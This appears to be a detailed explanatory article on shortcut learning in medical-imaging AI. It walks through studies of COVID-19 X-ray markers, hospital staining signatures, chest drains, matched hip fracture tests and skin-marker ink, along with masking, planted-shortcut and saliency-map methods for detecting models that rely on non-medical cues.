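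The marker therefore had a large effect on the model, although other features kept its prediction for the positive image positive. In another test, the team moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. The predicted log odds rose by about 6.5, but the predicted probability stayed below 1%.

### Contrast and sharpness

Image collections would still differ without markers, because hospitals use different scanners, settings and image-processing software, which affect the contrast and sharpness of the whole picture. Contrast cannot be cropped out as a marker can, because signs of disease are themselves patterns of light and dark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to look for these features before training a diagnostic model.

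They took 46,894 X-rays without abnormal findings, split them at random into two halves and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only the contrast, because neither half showed disease. They trained a second network the same way for sharpness. They then ran both networks on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same months. The AUCs were close to 0.5, but rose to 1.00 when the team altered the contrast or sharpness of the positive images. The networks therefore detected the intended feature and did not react to COVID-19 itself.

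On COVIDx, a widely used public collection, the sharpness network had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast network 0.81, although neither was trained on COVID-19 labels. On three collections that medical professionals put together, the AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. If the disease changed contrast enough to explain the COVIDx result, the contrast network should have done well on those collections too.

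Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, where the labels again came from laboratory tests. They tested both models on three outside collections.

| Training data | Internal AUC | University of Wisconsin | Valencia region, Spain | Multi-institution archive (MIDRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

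A developer choosing by internal score would pick the COVIDx model, whose performance elsewhere was barely better than guessing. Its perfect score should have raised suspicion, since some people with a positive laboratory test have nothing visible on an X-ray. The experiment does not show how much of the failure was due to contrast and sharpness, because COVIDx may contain other shortcuts. The networks can also find only the features that researchers train them to find. Still, the Henry Ford result supports DeGrave and Janizek's advice in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases.

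### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

The problem also appears in microscope images of tissue. Laboratories freeze tissue or preserve it in formalin, stain it with slightly different mixtures for different lengths of time, and scan it on different machines. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides of six cancer types from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive of data from many hospitals.

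A network trained to recognise which hospital a slide came from had an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A model given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the network's performance. Methods that even out slide colours reduced the network's AUC, but it remained above 0.85 on average. In a simulation using slides from a single hospital, one group was given an artificial staining fault. When every slide in that group had the fault, a network separated the groups perfectly, and the strongest colour correction reduced the AUC only to 0.934.

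*Biased data, biased AI* reports a similar result for 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same archive. A separate classifier could identify the institution with more than 86% accuracy from the internal numbers of a network trained to classify cancer types, and with 70% accuracy from those of a network trained on ordinary photographs. These results don't show that the cancer network's diagnoses depend on this information.

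Howard and colleagues tested the effect on predictions by changing how they split the data. In ordinary threefold cross-validation, researchers divide the slides into three parts, train on two and test on the third, and repeat this until each part has been the test set. Slides from one hospital usually end up in all three parts. Howard's team instead kept all the slides from each hospital in one part, so that no model was tested on a hospital it had been trained on. They used an optimisation program to group the hospitals so that each part would have a similar share of each outcome.

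With the ordinary split, the models could predict 56 of 58 features of the patients or tumours. When no hospital supplied both training and test data, the AUC fell for 51 of these 56, and for 20 the models no longer did detectably better than chance. The average fall over all 58 was small, 0.069, but for some features the models lost almost all their predictive ability. For the genetic ancestry of breast cancer patients, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Patients' ancestry differed between hospitals, so the models could have used a hospital's staining to predict it.

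Performance fell much less for the features that pathologists judge from slides. The models could still predict tumour grade in the head and neck and kidney cancers and separate the two main types of breast cancer, with little or no loss. Several genetic mutations, which pathologists do not normally read from a slide, became undetectable, although others, such as TP53 in breast cancer, remained detectable. This fits the theory that a model has less to gain from a shortcut when the image contains a strong sign of the label. The result is reassuring for expert labels in particular, because a model that predicts tumour grade as well at unseen hospitals is at least not depending on the stain of the hospitals it was trained on.

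### When a drop has another cause

A lower external score does not by itself show that a model used a shortcut, because the new hospital may have different patients. In Zech's study, most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Even a model that relies only on real signs of pneumonia might be less accurate on the outpatients' milder cases.

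Labelling habits can differ too. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one at NIH or Indiana. As an invented example, suppose a model ranks a clear case above a negative 90% of the time. At a new hospital, 20% of the positive labels are only possible cases that look no different from negatives. The model's AUC there would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, even though it works exactly as before. Conversely, Zech and colleagues point out that a model tested internally on noisy labels may score higher on an external set of clear cases hand-picked by a doctor.

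When there are few cases, it is hard to tell a real drop in performance from chance. In Zech's study, the AUC of the NIH model fell from 0.750 to 0.725 at Indiana, and that of the Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 to 0.756. Neither drop was statistically significant, but 39 positive cases are too few to rule out a real loss. In the pathology study, some of the mutations were rare, so part of the decline in predicting them may be due to chance. Howard and colleagues add that keeping hospitals separate can hide a true biological link if only one hospital's patients show it.

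Researchers therefore need more evidence than a drop in scores at outside hospitals to conclude that a model used a shortcut. Zech's team varied the pneumonia rates and found that this opened and closed the gap between internal and external scores. DeGrave's team found that the gap remained when they changed the labels, and that the model's output changed when they changed the markers. The pathology study has less of this evidence, since its team accepts that differences in tissue processing, scanning or patients could have caused some of the declines.

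### When a shortcut passes the test

A model can also use a shortcut to pass an external test. A shortcut carries over if the model can recognise the feature it relies on at the new hospital and the feature is linked to the label there in the same direction. DeGrave and colleagues checked the first condition by training networks to predict two features, the patient's sex and the X-ray's projection (whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front). Every network had an AUC of at least 0.949 on the dataset it was not trained on. A COVID-19 model could therefore recognise both features at new hospitals.

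The published make-up of the datasets allows a rough check of the second condition. Men were somewhat more common in the positive collections than in the negative ones. A rule that calls every man positive would have an AUC of about 0.54 on both datasets, so it carries over but is weak. In Dataset II, 58.1% of the positive X-rays and 4.7% of the negative ones were front-to-back, and a rule that calls every front-to-back X-ray positive would have an AUC of about 0.77. In Dataset I the shares were about 26% and 40%, and the same rule would score about 0.43, worse than guessing. A network can recognise the projection in both datasets, but a model that learned this rule from the Valencia data in Dataset II would do worse on Dataset I because of it.

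DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They reason that half of the performance was lost at new hospitals and that shortcuts may explain some of what remained. One possible shortcut is the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. They measured the loss at new hospitals, but they did not measure how much of the external AUC of 0.76 came from shortcuts, though a contribution is plausible. Even without that figure, they are right to warn that passing an external test does not prove that a model uses the signs of disease.

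Some shortcuts still work at new hospitals because they reflect facts that hold almost everywhere. In the Allen School account, DeGrave gives the example of a model that recognizes from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and infers a higher risk of COVID-19. "The shortcut is not wrong per se", he said, but a doctor would expect the result to be based on patterns of disease in the image. Such a model might do fairly well at many hospitals without giving doctors any information beyond the patient's age.

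Routine medical practices, such as using chest drains or scanning patients who are too sick to move with portable machines, can have the same effect. Zech and colleagues warn that models that rely on these practices may generalise well yet have little clinical use. For instance, a model that detects chest drains would miss untreated patients arriving in an emergency department. In pathology, Howard and colleagues caution that a model that passes external validation may still have biases learned from a hospital's staining. They recommend further tests on new patients at individual hospitals when outcomes vary widely between sites.

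The Henry Ford model had a steady AUC of 0.75 to 0.79 on three outside collections, so it is unlikely to have relied heavily on the quirks of Henry Ford's scanners. The result is much weaker evidence against reliance on age, sex or the use of portable scanners, which could predict COVID-19 in a similar way at all four places.

How much passing the test shows therefore depends on which hospitals the researchers choose. They can estimate this beforehand by measuring how well the suspected shortcut alone scores on the external cases, as in the calculation for projection.

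## Experiments that hold a shortcut constant, edit it or plant it

Scanners, patients and labelling habits can all differ at a new hospital, so a lower AUC there can have several causes. To find out whether a model relies on a particular shortcut, researchers can compare only cases in which the shortcut is the same, alter it in the image, or build it into the training data, as Zech and colleagues did with their engineered pneumonia rates. These experiments make the cause of a change in the output clearer, but they often use images or patient groups that no hospital would normally see.

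### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

Doctors insert a chest drain after they find a pneumothorax, so the drain cannot be a reason for the diagnosis. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured how much drains affected the performance of a network that John Zech had trained on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then marked whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain, and the team scored the network on the two groups separately.

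The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

The paper also compares the share of alarms that were correct, which was 0.90 for cases with a drain and 0.60 for cases without. Part of this gap arises because the group without a drain has a quarter as many cases. If the network caught the same share of each group and the same false alarms counted against both, 0.90 in the larger group would imply about 0.69 in the smaller one.

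The gap in AUC does not depend on group size, but a difference in difficulty could also explain it. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see. As an example of difficulty alone lowering a score, the same paper describes a network that found 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported that excluding images with drains lowered performance on CheXpert as well as ChestX-ray14, so the pattern is not limited to one dataset. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used drains to explain why pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. Drains were more common in one sex than the other. The performance gap was significant when the data kept this imbalance (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers balanced the sexes for drains (p > 0.1). They concluded that drains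 caused a large part of the gap, although a gap that is not significant can still be real.

None of these comparisons fully separates reliance on drains from the difficulty of the cases, because the patients without drains may still have fainter signs of pneumothorax. Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax can separate the two. Difficulty might make a model miss a faint pneumothorax, but it would not make the model report one in a patient whose drain was inserted to remove fluid.

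*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) sets up such a test with CheXpert images. Half of its 1,152 training X-rays show both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half show neither. Its test set has 100 patients, 25 for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. A model that only detected drains would be 50% accurate overall but always wrong about patients who have just one of the two, so the researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

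With only 25 patients in a group, one patient changes the group's result by four percentage points. The shortcut is also more consistent in this training set than in real archives. A fifth of the pneumothoraces in Oakden-Rayner's test set had no drain, while this training set has no exceptions.

### Hip fractures after matching

A hospital's routines can leave many traces in an image besides a visible object such as a drain. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai health system in New York. A program extracted the expert labels from radiologists' notes, and 3% of the X-rays had a fracture label. The team trained one model to detect fractures and others to predict 19 facts about the patients or the hospital's procedures. All of them did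 better than chance. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture, 0.79 for whether the X-ray had been a priority order, and 1.00 for the model of scanner used.

To test whether the fracture model relied on this information, the researchers kept all 207 fracture X-rays from the test set and chose about 200 X-rays without a fracture in four different ways. They chose the first set at random. For the other three, a program matched each fracture X-ray with the most similar remaining X-ray without a fracture, using a longer list of variables for each successive set. Once the two groups have the same mix of ages or scanners, a model cannot use age or scanner to tell them apart.

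| How the X-rays without a fracture were chosen | Fracture model's AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables such as scanner, department and priority | 0.52 |

The model and the fracture X-rays were the same in every row. Once the groups matched on every variable, the model did no better than guessing (the last AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58). The matched patients without fractures were probably harder to judge, since matching raised the average age in the test set from 67 to about 75. But a model that detected broken bone should still have scored well above chance. A team that matched only on age and sex would have seen almost no change in AUC and might have concluded that the model was sound.

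The model was unusually likely to depend on such variables. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and then reduced it to ten summary numbers, which may have lost fine fracture lines. The scanner was the main source of variation between the images. Only 572 of the 17,587 training images showed a fracture, and the team simplified the training because it wanted to compare many models, not build the best one.

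Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger hip fracture model from Adelaide, the one that missed some of the subtle fractures. Its AUC was 0.99 both with random patients and after matching. It had about twice as many training examples as the Mount Sinai model, and it used one network to crop each image to the hip joint and a second to examine the crop at 1024 × 1024 pixels. The Adelaide data had fewer variables for matching, so the test cannot rule out a shortcut based on an unrecorded variable. Still, it shows that a model trained on the same kind of task need not depend on the variables that the Mount Sinai model used.

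Reliance on patient variables can mislead a doctor even when it improves the model's performance. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a recent fall triples the odds. A doctor who knows about the fall should raise the probability to about 8%. If the model has already raised its score because of signs of the fall, a doctor who treats the score as separate evidence will count the fall twice and arrive at 22%.

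The researchers simulated this by combining the image model's output with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, so the loss was small on average. Patient data alone gave a lower AUC of 0.79. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a model working without a doctor may as well use these variables.

### Ink beside the same skin lesion

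Matched patients can still differ in ways that nobody recorded. Photographing the same patient twice avoids this problem. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma network that had been approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 skin images. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with the violet ink of a surgical skin marker beside them. They made a third set by cropping the ink out of the pictures. Converted from percentages into patients, the results were:

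| Images | Melanomas caught (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The lesions were the same in both sets, so differences between patients cannot explain the increase. The AUC fell much less, because every lesion in the second set had ink, and a rise in all the scores leaves much of their order unchanged. A hospital using the network with a fixed cut-off would notice the false alarms, but someone who read only the AUC might not.

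In ordinary practice, ink would be more common on melanomas and could raise the AUC, as in the example D'Amour and colleagues gave. The experiment broke that link by marking every benign mole too. This made the network's response to ink visible, but it also produced a set of patients unlike those in a clinic.

The network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink, so it did not depend on ink alone. The experiment cannot show why the network responded to ink, but the researchers suggest that ink may have been especially common in the melanoma images used for training. Cropping out the ink also removed surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the picture, which may be why the cropped images gave better results than the original unmarked ones.

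### Hiding the lungs or the optic disc

Researchers can also hide the part of an image that experts would examine. If a model still matches the labels, it must be using something in the rest of the image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection, for five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and effusion (fluid around the lung).

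The team prepared five versions of the images and trained a separate set of models on each. One version was the complete image. Two others had the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle that also covered everything between them. The rectangle matters because blacking out only the lungs still shows their shape and leaves the heart visible. The last two versions kept only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle.

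On images masked in the same way as their training images, all the models had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for effusion. For pneumonia, the lowest AUC was 0.74, from the models trained with the whole rectangle hidden. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the projection scored 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. The masked images therefore contained predictive information beyond those three facts.

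To find out whether models trained on complete X-rays use that information, the researchers tested them on the masked images. For all five conditions, the models scored higher on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs. When the images showed only the lungs, cut out along their outline, scores for some conditions were close to or below chance. This is evidence that the models depend heavily on what lies outside the lungs. But the training data had no blacked-out images, so part of the drop in scores may be due to the unfamiliar masking. Images with only the lungs also differ more from the training images than those without them, because they keep fewer of the original pixels.

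Some of what remained was also real evidence. An enlarged heart is still visible when only the lungs are hidden, and fluid around the lungs collects partly outside the mask. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the lungs, models trained on complete images scored close to their normal level. Much of the missing information was therefore near the lungs, and some of it could be medical.

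To check how much an expert could still see, the team asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 images, including some from every masked version. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and he found two, one of them an enlarged heart. This makes it unlikely that the models owed their high scores mainly to signs that radiologists use. But he was the only reader, did not know the projection and found even the complete images difficult, so the test is weaker evidence about any particular condition.

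An external test supports the same reading. On 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the models trained without the rectangle had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58. What they had learned from the rest of the image in PadChest was of little use on the new collection, as expected if it was a quirk of PadChest. The models trained on complete images also did poorly, with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.72, so differences between the collections must explain some of the loss.

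The team ran the same experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina that five experts had labelled for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors diagnose it by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly how much of the disc a hollow called the cup takes up. Models scored 0.68 on complete photographs, 0.78 on the disc alone, 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 when a rectangle covered it. By this test, the models seemed to be using the right part of the image.

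A further experiment raised doubts about which features of the disc the models were using. The size of the disc is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. The researchers enlarged the mask in photographs of either the healthy or the diseased group and left the other group's unchanged. For the models trained on the disc alone, the smallest enlargement was enough to raise the AUC to 1.0. Enlarging the mask also lets in a ring of tissue from outside the disc, so size may not be the only thing that changed. Still, a masking test can show that a model uses the right region without showing that it uses the right feature there. Sourget and colleagues note that clinicians also tend to call small discs healthy and large ones diseased. A model trained on labels with this bias would agree with the experts partly by repeating their mistake.

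### Predicting beer drinking from a knee X-ray

Besides masking the experts' evidence in an image, researchers can choose a target for which the image has none. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, all from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

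The scores measure how much a model can gain from a shortcut unrelated to knee disease. They do not measure agreement with experts, because no expert had judged these targets. The researchers wrote that the models were not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer, but that the results were not mere chance either.

One likely shortcut is recognising the clinic where the X-ray was taken. In a separate paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) reported that a network could identify the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and the centres had different kinds of patients. As an invented example, if two centres were the same size and 60% of patients avoided beer at one and 30% at the other, a model that only recognised the centre would have an AUC of 0.65 for predicting who avoids beer.

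Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* adds that a model could learn the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to block one shortcut, the models learned another that they had not used before, and the attempts had little success overall. A developer who removes the scanner's marker from a set of X-rays therefore cannot assume that the model's remaining score comes from detecting the disease.

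Some of the 0.73 could come from the patient's anatomy, because men drink more beer than women on average and have larger knees. That would still be a shortcut, but it would work at other hospitals. The experiment is also artificial because the models had no true sign to learn. A model trained on fractures does, and it may rely little on cues about the clinic if the sign is clear enough. The result is most useful as a warning about weak scores, since the clinic, the scanner and the patient's sex might together produce an AUC of 0.70 for a new finding in X-rays.

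### Building the shortcut into the training data

In the experiments described so far, the researchers had to work out what a model had learned from an existing archive. If they plant the shortcut themselves, they know how strongly it correlates with the label, and they can test the model on images where that correlation is absent.

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) first showed that networks could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.96, and age with an AUC above 0.90. They then planted a shortcut by training networks to make a diagnosis from X-rays in which such a trait was correlated with the label. The networks tended to exploit the correlation and did poorly when it was missing from the test patients, for instance when all of them were men.

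In one experiment, networks were trained to detect congestive heart failure on X-rays skewed towards patients over 63. A network trained in the standard way had an AUC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). Another, trained with transfer learning, which starts from a model that has already learned a different task, had an AUC of 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The X-rays therefore contained enough information to do much better than 0.66, so the standard network's weakness came from what it had learned and not from poor images. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

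Age is an awkward example of a shortcut, because doctors also consider it when they suspect heart failure. But they already know the patient's age, and they order an X-ray to learn something else.

Other researchers plant marks that have no medical meaning. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds faint noise or a square, in a fixed or random place, to skin images and CheXpert X-rays. The noise and squares stand in for the effects of scanners, hospital tags and medical devices. The mark correlates with the label in the training images but is equally common in both classes in the test images. The researchers vary how closely the mark follows the label, and in some runs they plant two marks, each tied to a different class. They use this set-up to evaluate a method for preventing shortcuts.

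Researchers can measure how much a model relies on the mark by comparing its accuracy on new images that keep the link with its accuracy on balanced ones. A model that detected only the mark would do no better than guessing on the balanced images, just as the invented drain detector would at a hospital that X-rays every patient before treatment. If a model uses both the mark and the disease, the drop in accuracy shows how much the mark contributed.

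A square is easy to control but resembles little that a scanner produces. For *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) therefore used existing differences between breast MRI scans. From more than 100 features of the patients, devices and scanning procedures, they chose the strength of the scanner's magnet, which affects the whole image, and the orientation of the image. They built one dataset with a deliberate link between each feature and the label, along with comparison datasets without such links, so that researchers can train the same network on both kinds and compare the results. This is closer to what happens in a hospital, but patients scanned with a stronger magnet may also differ in other ways, a problem that adding squares at random avoids.

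Planting a shortcut shows that a network will use a feature of a given strength and visibility, but not that a model already in use relies on the corresponding feature in its own training data, where the link to the label may be weaker or the feature harder to detect. Experiments that vary the strength of the link help a hospital judge whether its own link is strong enough to matter. It can count how often drains accompany pneumothorax in its archive and compare that figure with the strength at which the planted marks began to mislead the networks. It can't as simply measure how easily a network detects a drain, so it would still need to score its own model on patients with and without drains.

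## Inspecting and correcting the features a model uses

A hospital can compare patients with and without drains only if somebody already suspects that the model relies on drains. Otherwise, researchers can inspect the model to find which parts of an image influenced its answers. If they find features that experts would reject, they can try to retrain the model not to use those features.

### A watermark on the horse photographs

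Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They studied a deep neural network and an older kind of image classifier, a Fisher vector model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in categories such as car, train and horse. Both classifiers did very well on the test photographs, including those of horses.

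The team then mapped which pixels had contributed to each answer. The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark. Nobody had noticed the watermarks, since people rarely look through thousands of test images.

The team tested what the maps suggested by editing photographs, as DeGrave's team did with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Cutting the watermark out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from car to horse.

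The maps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a score and the scores add up to the output. The rule for each step is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

where *R* is the share that a unit of the network receives and *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that unit *i* contributed to unit *j*. Suppose that a late unit holds 6 points of the horse score. If a unit that responds to the watermark contributed twice as much to it as a unit that responds to a mane, the watermark unit receives 4 points and the mane unit 2.

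Other saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. These maps can disagree with relevance propagation about the same answer. Suppose a model's horse score is 2*t* + 3*h*, where *t* is 1 if there is a watermark and *h* is 1 if there is a horse. For a photograph with a watermark and no horse, the gradient is 3 for the horse and 2 for the watermark, although the whole score came from the watermark. Relevance propagation assigns 2 to the watermark and 0 to the horse.

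Checking maps one at a time is slow, so the team also wrote a program, SpRAy, to sort them. It computes a map for every image in a category, shrinks the maps to the same size and groups similar ones, so a person only has to look at the groups. For the Fisher vector model, the horse maps fell into four groups: a horse and rider, a watermark on an upright photograph, a watermark on a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

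SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses. Developers had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing its style strongly affected the output. The team had earlier inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this. A good result for one label is therefore weak evidence about the same model's other labels.

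### Changing an image until the diagnosis changes

A saliency map highlights part of an image but doesn't show which of its features mattered. If a map highlights the edge of a mole, the model might be using the mole's colour, its outline or the texture of the skin next to it. A counterfactual image is more specific, because it shows a change that would alter the model's answer.

To make one, researchers train a second network to produce an edited copy *x*′ of an image *x*. In its simplest form, the training minimises

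−ln *p*(other answer | *x*′) + λ × distance(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is small when the classifier assigns the edited copy the opposite label. The second keeps the copy close to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually add a term that penalises unrealistic images, because invisible noise can also flip the classifier's label, and an expert would learn nothing from looking at it.

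Alex DeGrave, who led the COVID-19 study, and colleagues applied this to skin images in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023). They made counterfactual images for five classifiers that separate melanomas from similar-looking lesions, and asked dermatologists to describe what had changed. Some changes involved features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but others involved features that they reject, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

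These classifiers used both accepted and rejected features, so they share the experts' reasons only in part. The method is limited because experts can name only changes that they can see, and because the editing network may change two things at once if they usually occur together in its training images. In that case, the classifier might depend on only one of them.

### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut

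Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven kinds of saliency map with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. All seven located the disease significantly less accurately than a human expert benchmark. The best of them, Grad-CAM, had the largest gap from the benchmark on small findings and on those with complicated shapes.

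If a map misses the disease, the model may be using something else, or the map may be a poor record of what the model uses. Comparing maps with outlines cannot show which is true, because nobody knows which pixels the model used.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by adding the shortcut themselves. For a model that estimates a child's stage of bone growth from a hand X-ray, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

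They tested whether a model relied on a mark by adding it to images that the model had not put in the class linked to that mark. If more than 85% of these images moved into that class, they counted the model as dependent on the mark. If fewer than 10% moved for every mark and class, they counted the model as clean. They then measured how similar pairs of maps were, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays and two of the four kinds of map.

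| Maps compared | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Tag-dependent model on tagged images, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Tag-dependent model against clean model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model depended on it. But they highlighted it almost as much when the model ignored it, so a bright tag on a gradient map is only slight evidence that the model uses the tag. No kind of map clearly showed reliance on the blurred background.

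The last row concerns an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not discover the problem from the maps. On their scale, 0.37 is weak similarity, so the gradient maps of the two models did differ. But an engineer with one model has no shortcut-free model to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

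They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Among those who were not warned, the median rating for a shortcut-dependent model was 4 when people saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model.

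With the warning, only TCAV explanations brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user has defined with example images, so the user must already have thought of the concept. Saliency maps left the median at 3 even for people who knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is somewhat more hopeful than earlier work. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues that some may be effective.

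The horse photographs show one way around this difficulty. Lapuschkin's team found the watermark without knowing about it beforehand, because it was visible and their program mapped the horse images together, including the one-fifth that carried it. An engineer who checks only a few images, or whose model depends on a blur, is much less likely to find the shortcut.

### Comparing maps when the cue is invisible

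Some cues have no visible form. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, but a person looking at a saliency map may not know which highlighted areas reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces visual inspection with a comparison of three models: the model under test, one trained to make the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex.

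OSCAR divides each image into regions and ranks them by how much they contributed to each model's output. It then combines these rankings across the test set into one ranking per model. If the ranking for the model under test is similar to the sex predictor's, the model may be using sex to make its predictions.

The two lists could also agree for an innocent reason, since the signs of sex and disease may lie in the same part of the chest. The method therefore also calculates a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that the balanced model already explains. The standard formula is

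*r*(T,S given B) = (*r*TS − *r*TB *r*SB) / √((1 − *r*TB²)(1 − *r*SB²))

where T is the model under test, S the sex predictor and B the balanced model. Suppose, with invented figures, that T and S correlate at 0.7. If T and B correlate at 0.6 and S and B at 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.4/0.69, or 0.58, and suspicion remains. If those two figures are 0.9 and 0.78, it is about 0, and the balanced model accounts for all the overlap.

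In tests on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations rose and fell with the strength of the planted link between the label and sex. Achara and colleagues describe this as correlational evidence. The cue can be invisible, but the auditor must name the attribute in advance, have it recorded for every patient, and have enough data to train a balanced model. A hospital could use the method to check whether a model relies on sex or age, but not to discover a padding pattern that nobody had thought of.

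### Shortcuts learned before any label

Many developers now build a medical model by taking a foundation model trained on many images without expert labels and fitting it to a smaller labelled set. One common way to train without labels is to teach a network to produce similar internal numbers for two crops of the same image and different numbers for crops of different images. A scanner's contrast or a hospital's marker helps with that task, because it appears in both crops and not in most other images.

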